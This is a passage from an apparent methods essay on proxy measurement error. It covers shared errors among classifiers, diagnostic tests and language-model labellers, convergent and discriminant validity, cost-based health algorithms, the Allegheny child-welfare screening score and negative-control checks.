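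This calculation uses only agreement between raters, so a rater who is right when the others share a mistake will receive a lower accuracy estimate. The method also needs at least three raters unless other information is available. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to only two language models that had classified code comments. Their labels alone could not have determined the error rates, but the study started the procedure from 400 human annotations and included an expectation that each model is usually right.

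### When two measures share an error

Now suppose that the agency's two classifiers were trained on the same past investigations and tend to make the same mistakes. Each is as accurate as before, but their reports have a covariance of 0.03 within each class. The share of fraudulent claims that both flag rises from 64 to 67 percent, and the share of honest claims that both flag rises from 1 to 4 percent. The caseworker's errors remain independent.

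| Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Caseworker | Claims if all errors are independent | Claims if the classifiers share errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,032 | 1,104 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 328 | 556 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 328 | 256 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 328 | 256 |
| Yes | No | No | 712 | 484 |
| No | Yes | No | 712 | 484 |
| No | No | Yes | 712 | 784 |
| No | No | No | 5,848 | 6,076 |

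The covariance between the classifiers rises to 0.1084. The other two covariances and the third moment do not change. An agency that still assumes independence will calculate k as 1.627 and θ(1 − θ) as 0.178, which leads to these results:

| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of fraud | 20% | 23.1% |
| Youden index of each classifier | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Youden index of the caseworker | 0.70 | 0.56 |
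| True positive rate of each classifier | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| True positive rate of the caseworker | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Chance of fraud when both classifiers say yes and the caseworker says no | 48% | 96% |

The method attributes the classifiers' extra agreement to accuracy, so the caseworker appears to be the least accurate of the three. This distorts conclusions about individual claimants more than it distorts the estimated prevalence. Of the 556 claims that both classifiers mark and the caseworker clears, 288 are honest, but the agency would believe that almost all 556 are fraudulent.

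The data don't show that the estimates are wrong. Seven unknowns can match seven frequencies, and these estimates reproduce all eight counts in the right-hand column exactly. Adding the shared error to the model doesn't help, because a covariance in each class brings the number of unknowns to nine, too many for seven frequencies to determine. The agency could correct its estimates if it knew the size of the shared error, but it would have to learn that from another source.

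A covariance of 0.03 is not extreme. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.19 among fraudulent claims and 0.33 among honest ones. Schoneberg and colleagues used studies in which the true disease status was known to calculate comparable correlations between two toxoplasmosis tests, which were 0.33 for infected pigs and 0.49 for uninfected pigs. For a stool test and a blood test for the parasite *Strongyloides*, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.17.

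### Simulation studies of medical tests

Medical statisticians have measured how much shared errors distort estimated error rates by simulating patients whose true disease status they know. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated data sets of 500 patients, half of them infected. Each patient had four antibody tests, which could share errors, and a culture test, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of four patterns of dependence and analysed them with five models.

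When the antibody tests tended to err on the same infected patients, the model that assumed independence was worst at estimating the accuracy of the culture test, just as it was for the caseworker in the fraud example. Its 95 percent intervals for the culture test's true negative rate contained the correct value in only 8.3 percent of data sets, compared with 96.9 percent for a model that allowed for the dependence. Assuming independence was still better than treating the culture test as perfect, which produced intervals that never contained the correct values for that test.

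Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed results from tests of 320 feverish patients in Thailand for melioidosis, a bacterial disease. Under different assumed patterns of dependence, the culture test's estimated true positive rate ranged from 60 to 74 percent, and one antibody test's estimated true negative rate ranged from 62 to 76 percent.

With four tests there are 15 free frequencies and nine unknowns, so an analyst can check whether independence fits. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, examined how well such checks work. They gave tests 1 and 2 a shared error among patients with the disease and left tests 3 and 4 independent. They varied the sample size, prevalence, test accuracy and strength of the dependence, which gave 504 combinations, each with 1,000 data sets.

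The independence model overestimated the true positive rates of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 0.094. Its 95 percent intervals for those rates contained the true value about 18 percent of the time. In samples of 5,000 this fell to about 5 percent, because larger samples made the intervals narrower but left them centred on the wrong value.

Three common checks detected a problem in 64.5 to 74.3 percent of data sets but were much worse at identifying the cause. The most sensitive check, which compares the observed correlation of each pair of tests with the correlation the model predicts, flagged the dependent pair in 12.1 percent of data sets and tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 64.9 percent.

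This happens because the model tends to fit whichever pair agrees most. In one setting, all four tests had true positive and true negative rates of 0.9. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87 percent of patients and the model predicted 86 percent, so the pair looked normal. Tests 3 and 4 agreed on 82 percent and the model predicted 79 percent, so the check flagged them instead. An analyst who then added a dependence between tests 3 and 4 would correct the wrong pair. The checks worked in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, but an analyst without ground truth cannot know whether this is true of their tests.

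Biological knowledge may indicate which tests are likely to share errors. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested models that include this knowledge. They based their simulations on studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, and on the simulation by Keddie and colleagues. They combined each of these four sources with three ways of generating dependence and three sample sizes, which gave 36 scenarios of 1,250 data sets each.

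Models that included the correct pairs were generally less biased than models that assumed independence, but they were not always accurate. In the tuberculosis simulations with 2,000 patients, even a model with the right structure overestimated the culture test's true positive rate by an average of 0.072.

The team also tried a model for analysts who don't know which tests are dependent. It allows for dependence between every pair of tests and pulls small dependences towards zero. This worked reasonably well when the dependence was only among people with the disease. When the model allowed for dependence among healthy people too, the fitting procedure reached a stable answer in only 78 percent of data sets. In samples of 5,000, the share fell to between 43 and 59 percent.

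In the HIV simulations, the independence model fitted the data badly, yet its estimates of prevalence and accuracy were unbiased. This is the reverse of the fraud example, so a good fit is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct error rates.

### How far language models share errors

Researchers now often get several inexpensive measures of the same text by having several language models label it. In the toxicity test by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, all three models were wrong together about three times as often on toxic responses, and about 16 times as often on harmless ones, as they would have been if their errors were independent.

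Larger comparisons show the same tendency. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for developer, which suggests that using better models will not by itself make errors independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

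Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much information is left when errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

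9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the figure above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. A majority vote of independent models with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 percent.

Some of this overlap could reflect sentences with more than one defensible label. Kohli accounted for this by grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them, but that explained only 6.8 percent of the shortfall, or 13.5 percent with finer groups. The Dawid-Skene method and a vote weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall. Both methods estimate how reliable each model is, but neither can add information that the models lack.

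An obvious precaution is to choose models from different developers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested it on 15 openly available models. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 percent of false claims would be accepted by both. That share would rise to 3.3 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.26, and to 4.2 percent if the correlation were 0.36.

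Gorbett and colleagues found those average correlations within and across model families when they read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families, rather than the same one, only reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the activity, the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The fact that two models come from different developers is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent.

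The team also detected some shared errors without labels by asking the models about pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors, but it misses every case in which both models accept only the false claim.

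Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models in a panel fail together. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), they cannot in principle determine this rate for three or more models. On one set of mathematics problems, all the models failed together on 5.2 percent of questions, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a statistical model based on pairwise correlations.

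### Conditioning on features of the text

Some shared errors are caused by observable features of the text. If long or technical passages lead every model to make mistakes, errors may be correlated across a whole collection but independent among passages of similar difficulty. Egami and Shin (2026) build a method on this idea in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. They assume that the labels are independent of one another given the true label, the features of the text and the other variables in the analysis. The text features can include length, language, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text's content and style.

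The method first estimates each model's error rates as a function of these features, using the same logic as the three-test solution. It then rescales every label. If T is a model's label, a its true positive rate and f its false positive rate for texts of that kind, the rescaled label is:

M = (T − f) / (a − f)

With a = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a positive label becomes 1.29 and a negative one becomes −0.14. These values look odd for a single text, but they average exactly 1 among real positives and 0 among real negatives. For three models, the method combines them into one score:

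H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

The score H has the same averages as each M, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates largely cancel out. If these mistakes raised the average of each M among real positives from 1 to 1.05, the average of H among them would be 0.992. A researcher can use H in place of the missing label in a regression.

Egami and Shin tested the method on simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements. They estimated the difference in tone between Facebook and television advertisements, a coefficient whose correct value was 1.314. Over 500 simulations with the three best labels, estimates from a majority vote were off by 0.186 on average, and their 95 percent intervals contained the correct value only 1.8 percent of the time. The new method's estimates were off by 0.002 on average, and its intervals contained the correct value 94.8 percent of the time. The simulated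 errors satisfied the independence assumption by design, so the result shows that the method works when that assumption holds.

A more demanding test used real labels. Experts had coded whether 1,412 online complaints in China accused prefecture officials of wrongdoing, and the researchers estimated how such accusations related to whether officials reported the complaint upwards. The experts' labels gave a coefficient of −1.039. Labels from single language models gave estimates from −1.869 to −0.388, while the new method, which combined three models' labels, gave −0.844. When the researchers resampled the data 500 times, the new method's 95 percent intervals contained the experts' figure 86.2 percent of the time. That is much better than the 15.4 to 57.2 percent for single models, but below the intended 95 percent. A method that used 500 of the expert labels reached 98.1 percent.

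The features must capture every important cause of shared error. The method also needs at least one model that is more likely to label a text positive when it is truly positive than when it is truly negative, and this must hold for every kind of text. If that model consistently mislabels sarcastic posts, the method may swap the two classes for those posts and produce confident but wrong estimates.

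With four or more measures, researchers can test part of the independence assumption. For texts with the same features, J measures give 2ᴶ − 2J − 2 more pattern frequencies than are needed to fit the model, which is none for three measures, six for four and 20 for five. Researchers can therefore compare the observed patterns with those the model predicts. They can also repeat the analysis with different sets of three measures, which should all give the same answer apart from sampling error. Egami and Shin warn that passing these tests does not establish independence. In the medical simulations, standard checks missed the dependence in a quarter to a third of data sets.

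No such test can detect an error that all the measures share completely. Suppose a researcher studies reoffending in neighbourhood B using a police log, a jail register, a court file and a newspaper's list of arrests. Each contains a few unrelated clerical mistakes, so the four records are independent given whether police arrested a person. The model therefore fits, and every set of three records gives the same estimate, which puts 12 percent of released people in the positive class. All four records also appear to identify that class accurately. But the class consists of people whom the police arrested, and the true reoffending rate is 40 percent. The researcher could discover the difference only from a source that does not depend on arrest, such as a survey of victims.

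## Convergent evidence from different sources

Victim surveys also contain errors, but these have little to do with policing. People forget crimes or choose not to mention them to an interviewer, however often officers patrol their street. If a survey and the arrest records both ranked the same neighbourhoods as the most dangerous, that would be some evidence that both track crime. Researchers call agreement between measures obtained in different ways convergent evidence. It usually supports the conclusion that a measure captures its target at least partly, which is less precise than an estimated error rate.

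### The argument from agreement

The argument has three premises:

1. The sources make errors for different reasons.
2. The target influences each source.
3. The sources would be unlikely to agree this closely if they were not tracking the target.

Sources with unrelated errors can still agree by chance. Two classifiers that each flag 5 percent of benefit claims at random will agree on about 90 percent of claims, because both leave most claims unflagged. Sources can also agree because they both measure something other than the target, such as poverty. An analyst therefore has to estimate how much agreement to expect if neither source measured the target.

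The answer determines how strongly the agreement supports the measures. An analyst might think there is a 50 percent chance that two measures track the target, and expect them to agree with probability 0.9 if they do. If they would agree with probability 0.1 when they do not track the target, seeing them agree raises the analyst's confidence from 50 to 90 percent. If that probability is instead 0.8 because both measures draw on the same records, confidence rises only to 53 percent.

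### Perrin and Avogadro's number

All three premises are credible in Jean Perrin's work on molecules. At the start of the twentieth century, some scientists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. Perrin, a French physicist, tried to settle the matter by estimating Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (about 18 grams for water).

One of his methods used tiny grains of resin in water. Gravity pulls the grains down while collisions with water molecules keep them from all settling, so they become sparser with height. If n₀ is the number of grains at the bottom and n the number at height h, then:

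ln(n₀ / n) = N m g h / (R T)

Here m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Perrin counted the grains under a microscope and solved for Avogadro's number, N. Other methods used the blue of the sky, the light that hot bodies emit and the helium that radium produces. In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed 13 estimates, which ranged from about 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³.

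A mistake in weighing resin grains cannot change how much helium comes from radium. Physical theory also explained why the number of molecules should affect each result. Agreement by coincidence was unlikely, because if molecules did not exist, there was no reason for the estimates to be within a factor of a thousand of each other.

Even so, four of the methods relied on the size of grains in a liquid, so an error in that size would have affected all four. They gave values between 6.5 and 6.9 × 10²³, while the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. The agreement was much better evidence that molecules exist than that any particular estimate was right.

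### A network of expected relations

Physicists had an exact theory linking Avogadro's number to each measurement, but psychologists who study anxiety or intelligence have much looser theories. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed testing a psychological measure against a nomological network, a set of stated regularities connecting the target to other quantities, at least some of them observable. Researchers use the network to predict what the measure should correlate with, then check those predictions.

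Their example is a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. An anxiety test would produce that result, but so might a test of academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition as the explanation.

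Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to varied predictions than to similar ones, because varied predictions depend on different parts of the theory. The shock experiment therefore adds more evidence than a second failed exam would. A correlation can also be too high. An intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, since children of the same age differ in intelligence.

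Such correlations can sometimes put bounds on the share of a test's variation that comes from the target. For example, if creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, a correlation of 0.40 between a creativity test and arithmetic knowledge means that at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity suggests that at least 36 percent is relevant. The relevant share then lies between 36 and 84 percent. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower bound tentative because the test and the task might share something other than creativity.

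People who disagree about the network will also disagree about the evidence. If one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same results can convince one that a test is valid and the other that it is not. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use such networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

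### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, devised a table for checking agreement between measures. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and report every correlation. One of their examples comes from a study of 166 people, which measured intelligence and effort by peer ratings and by objective measures:

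| | Intelligence (peers) | Effort (peers) | Intelligence (objective) | Effort (objective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (peers) | (0.85) | | | |
| Effort (peers) | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Intelligence (objective) | 0.46 | 0.29 | not reported | |
| Effort (objective) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 | not reported |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which are high for both peer ratings.

The convergent evidence is the correlation between two methods of measuring the same trait, which is 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort. On their own, these figures look encouraging.

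Different methods' measurements of the same trait should correlate more strongly than their measurements of different traits. Peer-rated effort passes one such comparison, since it correlates only 0.29 with objectively measured intelligence. But peer-rated intelligence correlates 0.46 with both objectively measured intelligence and objectively measured effort. Peers' ratings of intelligence may reflect hard work as much as ability.

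Campbell and Fiske also want the same-trait correlations to be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Here both same-trait correlations are lower than the 0.66 between peer ratings of intelligence and effort. The objective measures of the two traits correlate at only 0.10, so much of the peer-rating correlation probably comes from a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences their rating of each trait. A final criterion, that the traits show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method, can only be tested with at least three traits.

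In most of the studies that Campbell and Fiske collected, the method affected scores more than the trait did. In one study, researchers interviewed 57 people about their attitudes to their fathers and their bosses. The two attitudes correlated 0.64, which could have been taken as evidence of a general attitude to authority. But when the researchers measured attitudes to bosses with a checklist, the results correlated −0.10 with those from the interview.

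### How a shared source produces agreement

A simple model shows how much agreement a shared source can create. Let S be something other than the target that affects both measures, such as the general impression behind a halo effect. If every variable has a variance of one, the measures are:

X₁ = a₁Y\* + b₁S + e₁

X₂ = a₂Y\* + b₂S + e₂

The numbers a and b are loadings, which show how strongly a measure responds to the target and to the shared source. If the target, the source and the remaining errors are all unrelated, the correlation between the measures is:

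r₁₂ = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

With loadings of 0.5 on the target and 0.7 on the source, the correlation is 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74. An analyst might regard 0.74 as strong convergent evidence, but only 0.25 of it comes from the target. Other loadings produce the same correlation:

| Each measure's loading on the target | Each measure's loading on the source | Correlation between measures | Part due to the target |
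|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0 |

In this model, a measure's loading on the target is also its correlation with the target. Two measures that correlate at 0.74 could therefore be nearly perfect or useless, and a larger sample will not show which.

With two more measures that the shared source does not affect, the analyst could use the triple collocation formula. If their loadings on the target are 0.6 and 0.8 and they share no other errors, they will correlate 0.30 and 0.40 with X₁, and 0.48 with each other. The formula then gives 0.30 × 0.40 / 0.48 = 0.25, which is the square of X₁'s true loading. But the analyst needs evidence beyond these correlations to believe that the new measures are free of the shared source.

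Campbell and Fiske's examples suggest that a shared source can greatly affect the correlation between two measures. In a study of 125 people, observers rated each person's popularity and expansiveness in a group as part of the same task, and the two ratings correlated 0.84. When researchers measured the two traits by asking the other participants separate questions, the correlation was 0.47.

### What disagreement shows

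Disagreement between measures is just as ambiguous. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as expected, either test may be flawed, or the idea of the construct may be. Campbell and Fiske add that both methods may be inadequate, or that the supposed trait may not be a single thing. If hospital visits and self-reported pain give different estimates of medical need, for example, "medical need" may combine two quantities that a health system should measure separately.

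Two fairly good measures can also disagree because a shared source pushes them in opposite directions. If both load 0.7 on the target, but one loads 0.6 on the source and the other −0.6, their correlation is 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. This might happen if poverty raised one measure of need, such as emergency visits, and lowered another, such as planned operations.

When two measures disagree, the one that seems more authoritative isn't necessarily better. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as compulsively rigid, though the patient shows no sign of it on a test based on counting dots. The patient seemed easy-going, but the psychiatrist was swayed by seeing him lean over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be at least as good a sample of rigid behaviour as straightening the blotter.

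The history of the thermometer shows how other evidence can settle a disagreement. People first valued thermometers because the readings matched their sensations of hot and cold. Scientists then found that the readings related more regularly to other things than those sensations did. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. A theory of heat later explained why. Today a person who disagrees with a thermometer is usually wrong, although human sensation was the original standard.

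### Outcome cross-validation

Researchers can look for convergent evidence for a prediction model by training it on one proxy and testing it against others. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome cross-validation. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, which holds back some of the cases, it holds back some of the outcomes. A team might train a child-welfare score on foster placement, then check whether high-scoring children are also more likely to need hospital treatment.

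Domain experts first choose outcomes they expect to reflect the target. The team then compares the model's predictions with those outcomes, preferably within each group of people the decisions affect. Agreement across several outcomes suggests that the training proxy is suitable, provided the outcomes do not share its errors.

The method is useful when nobody can observe the target. A hospital, for example, has no record of true medical need. When researchers can observe the target for some cases, they can test a proxy directly. In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta does this with past data that contain both the proxy and the outcome it replaces. In two of six applications, Meta rejected every candidate proxy.

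### Health costs and illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested one of the commercial cost-based scores that health systems use to select patients for extra care. It compared patients' scores with their diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

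The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

Black patients in the full sample had, on average, 58 percent more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more. They had fewer outpatient visits per year (4.31 against 4.94) and more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that unequal access to care had reduced spending on Black patients relative to their needs.

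This disagreement between cost and illness could in principle mean that the illness measures were wrong. Diagnoses are also a proxy for need, because doctors can record a condition only if they see the patient. But poor access would tend to leave Black patients' conditions unrecorded and make the gap look smaller than it is, so the most obvious error in the illness data cannot explain the result. Unequal access would also lead cost to understate need.

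To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The result depends on treating the number of chronic conditions as a measure of need, although two patients with three conditions each may need very different amounts of care.

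According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, the researchers then retrained the algorithm on patients' biological data instead of insurance claims and reduced the bias by 84 percent. NIHCM, a health-care research foundation, explains that the researchers judged alternative models by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. The improvement was therefore measured with the same kind of evidence that had guided the redesign. An outcome that played no part in the redesign, such as patients' own reports of how well they can manage daily tasks, would be a more independent test.

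### Why records from the same agency are weak corroboration

A child protection agency may record many outcomes it could use for cross-validation, such as new referrals, whether an investigation confirms maltreatment, whether a family receives services, and whether a child enters foster care. A family usually has to come to the agency's attention before any of these can occur, so they aren't fully separate measures.

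Imagine two areas, each with 1,000 children, of whom 100 suffer maltreatment. The agency watches one area more closely and investigates 60 of the maltreated children there, but only 20 in the other. It confirms maltreatment in half of its investigations and places a quarter of the children it investigates in foster care. In each area, one in ten maltreated children needs hospital treatment for an injury. For simplicity, the agency never investigates a child who is safe.

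| | Closely watched area | Other area |
|---|---|---|
| Maltreated children | 100 | 100 |
| Investigations | 60 | 20 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 30 | 10 |
| Foster placements | 15 | 5 |
| Hospital treatment for injury | 10 | 10 |

Judging by either confirmed maltreatment or foster placement, children in the closely watched area appear to face three times the risk, even though the true risk is the same in both areas. A model trained on one of these measures would do well when tested on the other, and the problem shows up only in the hospital records.

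The agency's past decisions also influence its later ones. An earlier referral may make a caseworker take the next one more seriously, and it may also raise the family's risk score. NEJM Journal Watch raised this concern about a New Zealand study that predicted confirmed maltreatment from information available at birth, noting that the association might reflect surveillance or reporting bias.

Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree and recommend using different data sources, observers in different roles and different scoring procedures. Data from the same agency can still reveal problems. If a score for foster placement did not even predict confirmed maltreatment, the agency would need to find out why. But passing such a test provides little evidence about children the agency never investigated.

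### The Allegheny score and hospital injuries

Before August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County could look up a family's records but had no assessment tool (Allegheny County, 2024). Since then, they have also had a tool that scores the risk of foster placement. A score above 17 normally leads to a recommendation to investigate, which staff can reject only with a supervisor's approval.

A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who had helped to build the tool, published a test against hospital records in 2020. The researchers linked data on 47,305 children referred to the county between April 2010 and May 2016 with records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They compared children in the top 5 percent of risk with those in the bottom half:

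| Children with a hospital encounter, per 100 | Top 5 percent of risk | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from any cause | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The team also checked hospital encounters for cancer, which maltreatment should not cause, and found no association with the score. This makes it less likely that high-scoring children simply use hospitals more, although childhood cancer is so rare that the check could miss a modest association.

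This is better evidence than another child protection record would be. Hospital staff do not place children in foster care, and a broken arm is an injury whether or not a caseworker knows the family. The large differences in the table would be surprising if the score reflected only the agency's practices.

The two sources are still connected, because doctors and nurses report suspected maltreatment. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that medical staff made about 9 percent of the county's neglect referrals and 16 percent of its abuse referrals. The hospital data went back to 2002, so some injuries may have happened before the referral and even prompted it. Several studies that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite suggest that doctors are more likely to suspect abuse when a child is Black, so a diagnosis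 of abuse could share a racial bias with the referral data. Injuries from any cause depend less on a doctor's suspicions, and the difference there was threefold instead of tenfold. But that category also includes ordinary accidents, which would narrow the difference even if the score were valid.

Poverty could be another shared source, since it may raise both the risk of injury and the chance of contact with the agency. The cancer comparison would not detect this unless poverty also affected cancer encounters. The hospital data are also more informative about physical harm than about neglect, which is the main subject of the referrals the tool helps screen.

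Perrin's methods all had to produce the same number, whereas the Allegheny score only had to rank children in roughly the right order. Comparing the top 5 percent with the bottom half does not show whether a child with a score of 18 is in more danger than one with a 17, although that one-point difference can change the recommendation. About 85 percent of the children in the highest-risk group had no hospital encounter for an injury.

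Tests elsewhere have produced similar results. In New Zealand, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics, half of the children hospitalised for injuries related to maltreatment had been in the top 10 percent of a risk score at birth. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports that in San Diego County, risk levels had no relationship with medical encounters unrelated to maltreatment. These results make it less likely that the Allegheny finding was a local accident, but poverty and reporting by doctors could have affected the results in all three places.

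Allegheny County has continued to use and revise its tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined referrals from 2010 to 2019 to find out how the tool had changed decisions. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children than those involving white children. The gap was 3.3 points smaller afterwards. The gap in removals from home within three months also fell by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. These estimates assume that the gaps would not have changed in the same way without the tool.

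The study also found fewer false positives and false negatives among both Black and white children, but it used later removals from home to decide which screening decisions were mistakes. A decision to investigate would count as correct even if the county then removed the child unnecessarily, as would a decision to screen out a maltreated child who never came to the county's attention again. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, had also worked on the tool and describe its second version, with two colleagues, in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Repeating the error analysis with hospital injuries in place of removals would show whether the improvement extends beyond the agency's own decisions.

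## Testing whether a model measures something else

A child-welfare score that measured only poverty could correlate with records of hospital injuries, foster placement and school absence if all three are more common among poor families. Adding more such outcomes would make the evidence look stronger without showing whether the score measures maltreatment or poverty.

To tell whether a model measures something else, researchers need discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure does not track something it is not supposed to measure. They can look for this evidence in Campbell and Fiske's matrix, a table of correlations. They can also check for a result that should not occur, or test whether a score predicts an unintended outcome better than the intended one.

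### Negative controls

A negative control is a check for an association that should be absent if the analyst's assumptions hold. In a well-known example, many studies had found that older people vaccinated against flu were much less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated ones, but the vaccinated people might simply have been healthier. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) therefore followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over and compared their risk of death before, during and after the flu season. A flu vaccine cannot prevent deaths when there is no flu, so any apparent benefit outside the season points to bias. The systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* reported that nearly half of the studies it examined still found a significant benefit outside the season after statistical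 adjustment.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid control outcome. The exposure under study must not cause it, and it must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Deaths outside the flu season meet the first condition because the flu vaccine cannot affect them, and largely meet the second because frail people are more likely to die in any season.

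Nobody can fully test the second condition, and few researchers justify it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which only 4.3 percent of the papers explained why the control should share the bias. Even when there is bias, a control may show no association because it has too few cases or because two biases cancel out. *Negative controls* also warns that an association with the control may come from a problem that does not affect the main result.

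### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test helps explain how much evidence a passed check provides. Mayo (2019) argues in *Severe Testing* that a claim has not passed a severe test if researchers did little or nothing that could have refuted it. Mayo (2025) states in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it passes a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. The same check can be likely to expose a large flaw but unlikely to expose a small one.

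The 2020 hospital study found no association between the Allegheny child-welfare score and cancer, but Vaithianathan and colleagues had also run this check on the second version of the scoring tool, using 82,211 referral records. They reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a later hospital encounter for high-risk referrals with the odds for other referrals. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

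| Odds ratio (95% interval) | Injury from any cause | Injury from abuse | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Black children | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
| Non-Black children | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

For all children together, the interval for cancer includes 1, and the team concluded that there was no strong correlation. Given the width of that interval, the check had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 1.46, the figure for abuse injuries, but only about a 50 percent chance of detecting one of 1.3. It would therefore probably have detected a bias large enough to explain the whole association with abuse, but could easily have missed one that explained most of it.

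The check failed among non-Black children, whose odds ratio was slightly higher for cancer than for abuse injuries. This could be chance, and some children appear in the data several times, so one sick child may count more than once. It could also mean that high-scoring families use the hospital differently from other families.

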